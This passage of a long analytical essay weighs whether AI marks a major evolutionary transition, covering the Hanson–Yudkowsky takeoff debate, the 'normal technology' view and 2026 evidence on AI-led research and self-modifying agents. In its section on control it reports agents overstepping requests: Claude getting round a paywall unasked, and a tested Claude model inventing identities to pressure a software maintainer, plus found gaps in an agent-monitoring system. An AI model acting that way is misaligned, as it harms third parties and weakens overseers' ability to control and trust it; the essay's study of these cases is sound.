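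Yudkowsky answers the objection that each step might be much harder than the last by pointing out that evolution got from apes to humans without needing ever longer for each step. This is some evidence about brains up to human level, but little evidence about anything beyond it. A reader of *Optimization and the Singularity* pointed out that some problems have a best possible method. A crude way to sort 1,000 items takes about a million steps and a good one about 10,000, but every method has to look at each item at least once, so later improvements cannot keep matching the first. Nobody knows how far intelligence is from any such limit.

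### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for past leaps in the size of the human economy. He used population estimates to measure the economy for most of history, since people lived near subsistence and a larger economy mostly meant more people. He found a few long periods, which he calls growth modes, in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace, and the pace jumped from one period to the next.

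Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates covering two million years. One simply adds the modes together. The other combines an old mode of size x with a new one of size y by the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a determines how sharply the new mode takes over. Hanson's estimate for farming is 2.4, which means a sharp change, perhaps because farmers and foragers competed for land. For industry it is only 0.094, which means a gradual one, in which farming and industry helped each other. Both models allow a forecast if the next jump in growth resembles earlier ones:

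| Growth mode | Doubling time if modes are added | Doubling time with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode | About 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The formula gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. The actual economy takes about 15 years to double because, in that model, the change from farming to industry is still under way.

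The models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but their forecasts differ enormously. Hanson prefers the formula, which gives the more dramatic forecast. He also tested how well each model would have predicted twentieth-century growth from data up to 1900. The economy grew 37-fold. The model that adds the modes predicted 35-fold growth, and the formula predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put industry's takeover later.

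Hanson gave general readers a simpler version in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. He concludes that after another such jump, the economy's doubling time would be between a week and a month. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by 250 and 60 gives three weeks to three months, so his range makes more sense if he started from the 6.3 years in his model.

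He is less certain about the date. The economy doubled about nine times under foraging and seven under farming, and had already doubled ten times under industry, so by that pattern the next jump was overdue. But if industry lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the jump would come around 2075.

### Why Hanson expects a shared speed-up

Hanson thinks an economy has so many parts that improving one usually does little for the whole. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite huge changes in technology. Even extremely cheap manufacturing would affect only a small part of a rich economy. Labour is different, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

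Machines that could do most people's jobs would therefore speed up almost everything. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, and the cost of each machine would fall with the cost of computing. The bigger economy would then spend more on improving computers. Hanson stresses that human-level AI could produce a new growth mode even if it never redesigned itself or became more intelligent, whereas the leap Yudkowsky describes depends on AI redesigning itself.

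Hanson also doubts that a small team could keep such gains to itself. His example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson thinks useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few brilliant ideas.

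Yudkowsky replies that a computer mouse does not design better mice. He says things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

They also disagree about how easily discoveries spread. Early humans could not share their better brains with chimpanzees, because separate species cannot normally exchange genes. Farmers and factory owners could copy one another, so in Hanson's account the first to adopt farming or industry gained a much smaller lead. Yudkowsky answers that people could not install an AI's better thinking methods in their own brains, but Hanson points out that this does not explain why other AIs could not use them. How far one AI could get ahead may depend on how similar its rivals are and how well its developers keep secrets.

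### Which ideas have been tested

Hanson distrusts Yudkowsky's theory partly because few other people have used it. Yudkowsky worked out much of it himself, whereas thousands of researchers have spent decades applying the concepts of growth economics to different cases.

Hanson tried to test the scheme against history. He took it to imply that the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. But by his estimates, the jumps that came with the first humans, farming and industry were similar in size. He also thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and their writing did little to help farmers.

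Yudkowsky had not meant to make that prediction, and he thinks growth is a poor measure of better design. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more food would replace the old kind, yet there would be fewer wolves if the supply of prey were fixed. He also sees farming differently, arguing that it led to trade and debt records, and so to writing, and that its surpluses fed people who could specialise. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed some other data to justify his confidence in them.

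This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, because a theory that makes few predictions about the past is hard to check before the event it is meant to forecast. But Hanson's forecast is less well tested than he suggests. Economists have checked their general ideas about growth many times, but not the claim that growth modes follow one another in a regular pattern, since there have been so few modes.

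### Drawing a trend through a few events

Yudkowsky relies on two past leaps and Hanson mainly on two jumps in growth. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objects that two transitions cannot show that history has a series of "phases" governed by a simple formula. Ege Erdil replies that assuming today's growth rate will last forever would be equally unjustified.

Even if Hanson is right that the jumps follow a common pattern, two jumps are weak evidence about the size of the next. If all three sizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle one or the largest, so its chance of falling between the first two is only one in three. With n past cases, the chance that the next falls within their range is (n − 1)/(n + 1). Eight cases would raise it to seven in nine, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's eight transitions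 are too different to treat as repeated measurements of one thing.

Hanson sometimes extends his series back to include the growth of animal brains. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, his later post, goes back further, to the growth of genomes. This adds cases, but only by changing what he measures, from genes to brains to economies. His data on foragers are also thin. For the period before 10,000 BC, he had only two population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

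Charts like those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil are another kind of evidence. They plot how long ago milestones such as the first cells, language and computers occurred against the time until the next one, and the gaps shrink towards the present. But the choice of milestones alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million, and so on. Each gap is then a tenth as long as the one before, and if both axes go up in powers of ten, the points form a straight line. A historian in 1500 who remembered recent events in more detail than older ones could have drawn a similar chart, with change appearing to speed up towards 1500.

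Hindsight also makes the separation of many of the main animal groups during the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, look like a great burst of creativity. Yudkowsky recalls a biologist's argument that the early members of these groups did not differ nearly as much as their descendants do.

Gaps in the evidence can also make a change look sudden. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson cites archaeologists who found that people were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought. He takes this as support for his model, because it counts against a separate revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. But new finds could also make his own transitions look more gradual.

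In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) rejects the whole story of exponential progress towards superintelligence as dramatic but wrong. Yudkowsky objects more narrowly that Kurzweil's approach treats the curve as more fundamental than whatever causes it. Yudkowsky's own argument could be made without any chart, because it rests on how a self-improving AI would work. Hanson avoids hand-picked milestones by measuring the economy, but other curves can fit much the same data.

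A researcher at Open Philanthropy describes economic history as one long acceleration, in which the economy has tended to double faster as it has grown. More people have more ideas, which raise output and so support more people. *A note on historical economic growth* finds explosive growth this century plausible whether history is read as one long acceleration or as a series of growth modes, but finds no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern.

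Accelerating curves have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in the 1960s and its rate has fallen since. When Hanson fitted a similar curve to economic output, it reached infinity in 2004. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had built such a model conceded that the data were too poor for advanced mathematics to be clearly better than verbal argument. He added that any curve will fit the data if a model treats every departure from the curve as error.

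### What the evolution of humans can show

Human evolution shows that general intelligence is possible and that a process without foresight can produce it. It also shows that experience can be a bad guide to something new. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines a debate, set before civilisation, about what the newly evolved humans might achieve. A sceptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing any complex machines. The argument sounds reasonable but turns out to be wrong. When a reader asked whether the story was just a superficial analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was, and said that if it proved anything, "the debate would have just ended."

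He uses the difference between humans and chimpanzees to argue that a small change in design can have enormous effects. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago and still share most of their DNA. One improvement may have led to another, or human brains may have crossed some threshold.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains the same facts differently. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and for most of its history this did not favour anything like the ability to build a civilisation. Once it did, the skills involved could improve quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so he expects steadier progress.

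Another explanation is that people pulled ahead mainly because culture let them keep what they had learned. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that a generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, and almost everything learned is lost when it dies. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. If the cultural explanation is right, AI is unlikely to repeat that particular leap, since developers can already save and copy what a system learns. Yudkowsky also emphasises how much learning is lost between generations of animals, but he expects AI's ability to redesign itself to bring a new advantage.

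The analogy cannot show how long an AI leap would take, because the answer depends on which part of evolution one compares with AI research. If the leap to human intelligence took six million years after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees, it took about 1 percent of the time since the first nervous systems. The same share of the roughly 70 years of AI research is about eight months. But six million years is only 0.15 percent of the history of life, which would give less than six weeks.

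Human existence is also weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that nobody would be around to notice on planets where it never evolved, which is also the idea behind Carter's hard-steps model. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, because humans could have existed without them. They suggest that complex learning is not extremely hard to evolve, though neither has built a civilisation.

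Finally, AI could progress faster than human intelligence did because engineers can run it on faster hardware and make it much larger than a skull would allow. These are good reasons to expect AI to develop differently from human intelligence, so they also weaken any forecast based on human evolution.

### What would favour each side

Since past leaps cannot settle the argument, better evidence would have to come from watching AI develop:

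| What to look at | Would favour Yudkowsky | Would favour Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements an AI makes to itself | Each leads to others at least as large | They shrink unless many other people and firms contribute |
| Source of progress | A few deep insights | Thousands of small improvements |
| The leading project's advantage | It keeps growing | Rivals soon copy what works |
| Economic gains | One project captures most of them | They spread across many firms and industries |

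Finding that AI speeds up AI research would not be enough to decide between them. If AI doubled the pace of research once and the pace then held steady, AI would resemble the compiler that never gets more than 25 percent faster. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the faster research producing further increases in speed.

Economic output provides another test. AI Impacts uses a definition under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It looked for similar patterns in the past and found two apparent cases of faster change, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, though estimates for such early dates are very uncertain. The test distinguishes gradual change from sudden change better than it distinguishes Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's. In one of Hanson's scenarios, the economy is doubling every year within three years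 of the first noticeable change, so that scenario might not count as slow either.

Hanson's theory would probably be wrong if machines could do most jobs cheaply and the economy still took about 15 years to double. Yudkowsky's would probably be wrong if AIs fully understood and rewrote their own designs but each new version brought a smaller gain than the last. Delay alone is weaker evidence against either theory, since Yudkowsky sets no date and Hanson allows about a century.

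## The view that AI is one more human technology

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would transform the world, but both expected it to begin a new era. Other researchers see AI as the latest of many inventions that help people use what others know. In their view, AI extends a transition that began with language rather than starting a new one.

The argument for this view has three steps. Developers build AI models from records that people made, people decide what the models are for, and the effects arrive only as institutions slowly learn to use them. Most of the first step comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The other two come mainly from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute a month later.

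### Models made from human records

A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know. Farrell and colleagues trace these technologies from spoken language through pictures, writing, print, film and video. Libraries, newspapers and internet search made the growing store of information easier to use.

Farrell and colleagues add social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate large numbers of people by simplifying what each needs to know. Suppose a drought ruins much of the wheat crop. Flour becomes more expensive, and bakers use less of it without having to hear about the drought. Farrell and colleagues call a summary like the price lossy, because it leaves out details that nobody can recover from it, such as what went wrong on which farms.

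In their view, a language model is a lossy summary of an enormous amount of human writing. Unlike a library catalogue, it can rework what it summarises, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. People tend to see the chatbot as a character instead, because storytellers have always used characters to pass on information.

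Farrell and colleagues think AI models lack the abilities that make culture worth passing on. People and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and form new goals, while cultural technologies only spread and organise the results. Alan Rogers's model of learners and copiers illustrates a similar point, since the copiers did well only while enough others were learning directly from the world.

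But the source of a model's knowledge does not determine what the model can do with it. A historian who knows about ancient Rome only from documents can still work out something that is in none of them.

### People in charge of the machines

Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal technology" alongside electricity and the internet, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They use the term to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society.

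Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the crane lifts it. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing code was only about a third of the work. A 90-hour project with 30 hours of coding would still take 63 hours if AI made the coding ten times faster. Narayanan thinks the work of deciding and delivering may even grow.

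He also doubts that machines will leave people behind. Someone from the ancient world would find us superintelligent because we have more learning and better tools, although our brains are no better. He regards AI as another tool, so he compares AI working alone with people who use AI, and thinks those people can stay ahead. They can do so only if their contribution still improves the result.

Turchin made a similar forecast, in which machines take over routine work and people move up to whatever is still creative. In his terms, moving people into the crane operator's position could count as a metasystem transition, because they would gain a new level of control over mental work done by machines. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a different transition, in which AI becomes the controller.

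### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. A laboratory might release a model that reads contracts well. Another company would then have to build a product around it that keeps clients' documents confidential, lawyers would have to learn when to trust it, and insurers would have to decide who pays for its mistakes. A better model would speed up only part of this process.

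*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives some evidence of slow adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

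These figures are old by the standards of AI, but Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still found that the American economy looked as it would if AI were a normal technology. Growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. In November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from How to Think About Technology, described the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it was boring.

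The argument does not cover deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to wait for institutions to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their newsletter, where they instead argue that society can strengthen its defences. Thompson is more worried, because AI develops abilities that its makers did not foresee.

Slow adoption is evidence against the sudden leap that Yudkowsky described, but much weaker evidence against AI being a transition. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that a gradual impact does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Earlier leaps, including the development of writing, were also gradual, so AI could take decades to change society and still be a similar leap.

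### A continuation of language

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count language as a major transition but don't count writing or print as separate ones. If writing and print only developed what language had begun, a machine built from written language may do no more than that. This is the best reason for leaving AI off their list. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also place AI in a more recent series, as a stage in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution.

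A technology that continues earlier ones can still have enormous effects. Farrell and colleagues credit advances in print with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and they think AI's potential impact looks greater when it is seen as a cultural technology.

The comparison with writing is weakest on inheritance, because a copy of a trained model already has the model's skills, whereas someone who reads a cookery book still has to learn to bake. Supporters of the cultural view could reply that people produced the material the model learned from and still decide whether to copy the model.

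The two versions of the argument also differ from each other:

| | Cultural technology | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedents | Writing, print, markets, bureaucracies | Electricity, the internet |
| What it covers | Large models | All AI |
| Main reason for doubting a machine takeover | The models summarise what people know and are not agents | Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI |
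| Whether future AI might not fit | Yes, if it is built more like an intelligent agent | Perhaps, but too far ahead to plan for |

### Writing could not plan or act

An AI agent can take a goal, work out the steps and carry them out, which a book or a printing press cannot do. AI may therefore differ in kind from the earlier technologies in the series that began with language.

Farrell and colleagues have a partial answer in markets and bureaucracies, which also produce results that no single person planned. A tax office can assess millions of people and pursue those who do not pay. But it acts through officials, who can already plan for themselves, whereas an AI agent can keep working when no person is involved.

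Their main answer in 2025 was that large models are not agents, and that making them larger would not make them agents. They saw no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not become one. Five months later, in a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell agreed that the models had improved but kept to the argument. He added that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking less about AGI. That remark is weak support, because a company's publicity is a poor guide to what its models can do.

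*AI as Social Technology* states the claim as it stood by May 2026, that it is a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim can hold even if an agent spends days on a goal somebody gave it, because such an agent may not be self-motivated. But it does not answer the objection, which was about planning and acting, regardless of who chose the goal.

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor any check on whether the agents had copied existing work. They still conceded that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

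They answer that a capable agent may still be too unreliable to leave alone. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, and always at the same tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. But if its failures are unpredictable, it has less than a 3 percent chance of getting through ten tasks in a row. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent cannot be at once general-purpose, fully automated and used where mistakes have serious consequences.

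He hopes that reliability will improve, which would weaken this answer. His argument would then depend on people choosing to keep AI under control. He considers a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people dystopian even if the AI behaves well, and he wants law and politics to prevent it. This is a reason to keep AI under control, but it isn't evidence that people will. Writing remained a tool without such intervention, so if AI remains one only through constant political effort, it is less like writing than the comparison suggests.

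### Claims that progress has overtaken

Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems designed to find things out for themselves were very far from human abilities. Agents that can make steady progress on long tasks have since narrowed that gap.

In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects apparently unrelated fields, except perhaps in a few narrow areas. That autumn AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so his claim is out of date for that field. His explanation has held up better. He thinks AI improves fastest at tasks whose results can be checked, and a proof is easier to check than, say, a choice of which problem deserves attention.

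A year earlier, he and Kapoor had argued that solving problems is not the only purpose of science. They cited the mathematician William Thurston, who proved the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, in papers that others found hard to follow. Researchers then left the field, although many interesting questions remained. AI could have the same effect on other subjects if it produces answers that nobody understands. This is a serious concern about the value of such answers, but it does not support the claim that AI could not find them.

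Their view of recursive self-improvement has also shifted. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, but by July 2026 Narayanan was asking his audience to suppose that it arrived within a year. He now defends the framework only until some discontinuity breaks the pattern, though he does not expect self-improvement in a laboratory to be enough to break it. New medicines would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and chaos would still make it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. He defended the comparison with past technologies again in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

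### Whether "transition" is only a label

A more general objection to calling AI a metasystem transition is that the term may just mean a very large change. In that case, if AI doubled the size of the economy, calling it a transition would tell us nothing new. Turchin's version of the concept is especially open to this objection, because he assumed that every qualitative change in a system comes from such a transition.

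Defenders can answer that a good definition leads to further predictions. A transition in individuality, for example, should bring some way of limiting conflict between the parts, and Turchin's law of branching growth predicts that the parts will multiply. Researchers could check both predictions, so the objection defeats loose uses of "transition" but not definitions that lead to testable predictions like these.

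The same complaint applies to the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", but reply that it is worth stating because the rival view treats AI as an exception to everything known about technology. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks how the word could suit a future in which AI systems think very much like people.

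They also predicted that 2027 would look much like 2025, and that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in AI's abilities is no reason to doubt their framework, because the framework concerns what happens after such a breakthrough. The economy is therefore a better test, and they would be wrong if AI transformed it within a few years, before institutions had adapted.

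### From "next" to "good" or "inevitable"

The history of cultural and social technologies gives little reason to assume that the next metasystem transition would be welcome, although Principia Cybernetica Web treats such transitions as a measure of progress. Print spread misinformation as well as knowledge. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key figures and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the financial crisis was building.

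A defender of Turchin could say that a new level of control is an improvement because it lets a system cope with more situations. The improvement is in what the system can do, and people may use that ability well or badly. A government with better records can collect taxes more fairly or persecute a minority more thoroughly.

The sequence of past transitions does not make the next one inevitable either. A list of them includes only those that happened, so it will always seem to lead to the present. Farrell and Shalizi complain that writers on AGI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve flawed human institutions and leave pure progress. People had to work hard to create the institutions that limited the harm from earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

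People can believe in transitions without thinking they are inevitable. Turchin wanted to keep other options open, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe evolvable AI as a possible major transition partly to persuade governments to control it.

Calling AI normal can encourage the opposite mistake, because people may take "normal" to mean acceptable. Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, and draws attention to the label's rhetorical effect. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean acceptable. They expect normal AI to bring the harms that earlier technologies brought to capitalist societies, including inequality.

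## What the AI of 2026 shows on the points in dispute

The views differ on five points, each of which needs its own test: who controls thinking, how information passes from one generation to the next, what reproduces as a unit, how a system organises its own flow of information, and how fast improvement can happen.

### Control

To join Turchin's main sequence of metasystem transitions, AI would have to direct human thinking or culture towards a goal and adjust in response to the results. Doing a mental task on request would not be enough, since a pocket calculator does that.

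The best-known case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026, having found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since his student days. He and Claude first developed some new ideas in a simplified setting, and he then guided the work to a part of the real problem that resembled that setting. After that, by his account, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

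For example, the argument links many copies of a step called a theta lift into a chain. Claude proposed that a sum of length X needed a chain of length √X, so a sum of length 1 million would need 1,000 lifts. This proposal astonished Alpöge, who says he has little mastery of the mathematics in the later part of the proof. He released the proof before learning that mathematics.

Other people could still be sure that the proof was right. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks, one by a second, independently written program. None found an error. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide for human readers, but the version of 22 November still relied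 on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

People chose the problem and decided when to announce the result. In between, Claude directed a long stretch of reasoning that a mathematician would once have had to direct. But the reasoning was mostly its own, and it worked toward Alpöge's goal throughout.

Something similar is happening inside AI companies. Campbell (2026) reported in September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. Claude can lead work without choosing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* ranks tasks by seniority. An engineer might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, while the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude could lead many tasks like the engineer's while people kept making the senior staff's decisions.

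People are also finding it harder to keep track of what AI does for them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees have instead started to build tools for monitoring the agents, work that Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

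This fits Turchin's law of branching growth well, because the parts under a controller are multiplying. The controllers here are people, as in Narayanan's comparison with the crane operator. Whether they stay in control depends on the information they get. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer no longer controls the temperature, and a manager who can read only a fraction of an agent's output is in a similar position.

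Agents have also gone beyond what people asked. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to reports of two such cases. In one, Claude got round a paywall, without being asked, to collect vote counts for a statistics project. In the other, a Claude model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute invented identities to pressure a maintainer of a real software project. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separately found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its working systems.

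In the paywall case, people lost control of the means but still chose the goal. The software maintainer case comes closer to meeting Turchin's definition, because the agent was trying to change a person's decision. However, a single attempt to manipulate someone falls far short of a stable level of control over human thought. The condition is partly met, because AI now directs some thinking that people used to direct, but mostly toward goals that people set.

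### Heredity

The broad biological definition requires a new way of storing and passing on information. AI has two candidates. Developers can copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or train a new model on text that an older one wrote.

Copying a model's weights passes on every skill at once, and it also allows an enormous number of heritable types. Even a model with 1,000 weights, each with two possible values, could exist in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, a number with 302 digits. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry would call this unlimited heredity. Researchers have also begun to treat weights as genetic material. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called GENOME that applies evolutionary operations directly to a model's add-on adapters.

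Training on another model's output is much less reliable. Suppose a model mentions some rare fact on one in a thousand of the pages it writes, and its successor learns from a thousand of the model's pages chosen at random. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. If the successor misses it, later models that learn only from the successor cannot get it back. Other rare facts disappear in the same way, so each generation's output is less varied than the last.

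Researchers call this model collapse. According to Zhang and colleagues, even a tiny share of machine-written text can trigger it, after which enlarging the training set no longer helps. They connect model collapse to the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He reasoned that machines below some critical size can build only simpler machines, while larger ones can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

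Computer checking could make it safer to train later models on machine-written material. The proof checker Lean rejects false proofs, for instance, so a model trained only on proofs that Lean accepted would not learn from false ones. But checking does not restore variety, so if every proof in the training set uses the same method, the model may never learn another.

One objection is that weights only repackage what people wrote. That is true of much of their content, but the biologists put language on their list because it was a new channel for passing on information, regardless of where the first speakers' knowledge came from. AI therefore meets the condition on heredity, more clearly through copied weights than through machine-written text, but this is only one of the signs Szathmáry looks for in a major transition.

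The breeder and ecosystem scenarios differ in who decides what gets copied. AI has some influence over its successors. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. But people still decide which models to train and release.

The same holds for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where people chose the tests. Zhang and colleagues describe another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which moves part of the selection inside the machine by letting the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they assess. But this happens in controlled stages and is still far from survival in an open environment, so the condition of ecosystem-like evolution remains unmet.

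### Individuality

After a transition in individuality, people or AI systems could reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. The most obvious sign would be growing dependence, and there is plenty of it.

Some of the evidence comes from a failed experiment in which METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

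Agüera y Arcas describes the same kind of change over a century. In the Antikythera chapter, he argues that his imagined weapon against electronic equipment would have done the United States little lasting harm in 1924, when only half of homes had electricity and most essential machinery was mechanical.

But none of this makes human reproduction depend on AI. Dependence on a tool is not enough to make people part of a new individual, since people already depend on the electricity grid and have not become part of one.

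AI also depends on people, who build its chips and power stations. But its reproduction is not tied to particular people, because a company can copy a model a thousand times without copying any of its users. Teams of agents do not form a unit of this kind either, as long as developers can copy one member without the others.

The condition is not met. If that changes, the first signs will probably come from companies built around an AI, because human generations are long.

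### Architecture

A change in how information flows through an AI would count as a new architecture only if it altered which abilities can develop next. Memory plays a large part in which abilities can develop. Barron and colleagues point out that the simplest abstract machines and a full computer differ in power largely because of the memory each can use to direct its next step.

Engineers have already made one change of this sort by having language models write out their working. Each time a model produces a piece of text, information passes through its layers in one direction. When the model writes out its working, it can read its earlier results and build on them, much as a recurrent brain feeds later processing back to earlier stages. This can matter a great deal. In the simulated market described earlier, accuracy collapsed once agents wrote out less of their working.

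The reflective architecture requires more, because the system itself has to alter the flow. Zhang and colleagues sort attempts at this by what the AI changes:

| What the AI changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Its instructions and working text | Self-Refine, Reflexion |
| Its memory or library of skills | SkillRL, AlphaApollo |
| Its weights | GENOME |
| The code that organises its work | STOP, Gödel Agent, Darwin Gödel Machine |

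Building a library of skills is a simple form of continual learning, since an agent can reuse what it works out on one task in the next. Rewriting the organising code comes closest to Barron and colleagues' idea. For example, an agent that used to submit programs without testing them might add a testing step, which would then apply to every later task.

So AI systems can alter their own flow of information, but the gains have tended to run out quickly. Self-Refine, which has a model criticise and revise its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, revision often lowers accuracy. For example, a model that got 70 out of 100 questions right would end up with 65 if it corrected five mistakes but changed ten right answers to wrong ones.

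Zhang and colleagues use a scale on which weak self-improvement means getting better at tasks by a fixed method, while strong self-improvement means getting better at improving. They conclude that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong kind. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model that proposes the changes stays the same, which limits how far the system can improve itself.

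Another system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, rates each version by an estimate of how well its descendants will do in the long run. Suppose one version scores 60 on a test and its descendants reach 61, while another scores 55 and its descendants reach 70. A search based only on current scores would keep the first and might discard the second. Rating versions by their descendants is close to what Barron and colleagues mean by a change in what can evolve, though here people built the test into the search.

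Zhang and colleagues think the missing ingredient is introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own workings and predict what a change would do. They prove that a program with this ability is possible in principle, but that no general method can decide, for every possible change, whether it would be an improvement. Current language models have only what Zhang and colleagues call quasi-introspection. They can sometimes monitor their own reasoning, but they have incomplete access to their own structure and limited depth of processing.

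Their standard is stricter than the one for animals. No human has a complete description of their own brain, yet Barron and colleagues count people as reflective because people can represent part of how they are thinking and change it. An agent that detects a recurring mistake and rewrites its routine to prevent it does something similar, so the condition is partly met. But nobody has shown that such a change opened up a range of abilities that earlier versions could not have reached by ordinary training.

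### Speed

Self-modifying agents work largely alone, whereas AI companies combine AI with thousands of people and a great deal of computing power. The question of speed is how fast that whole system improves, and Yudkowsky's theory depends on whether its gains compound.

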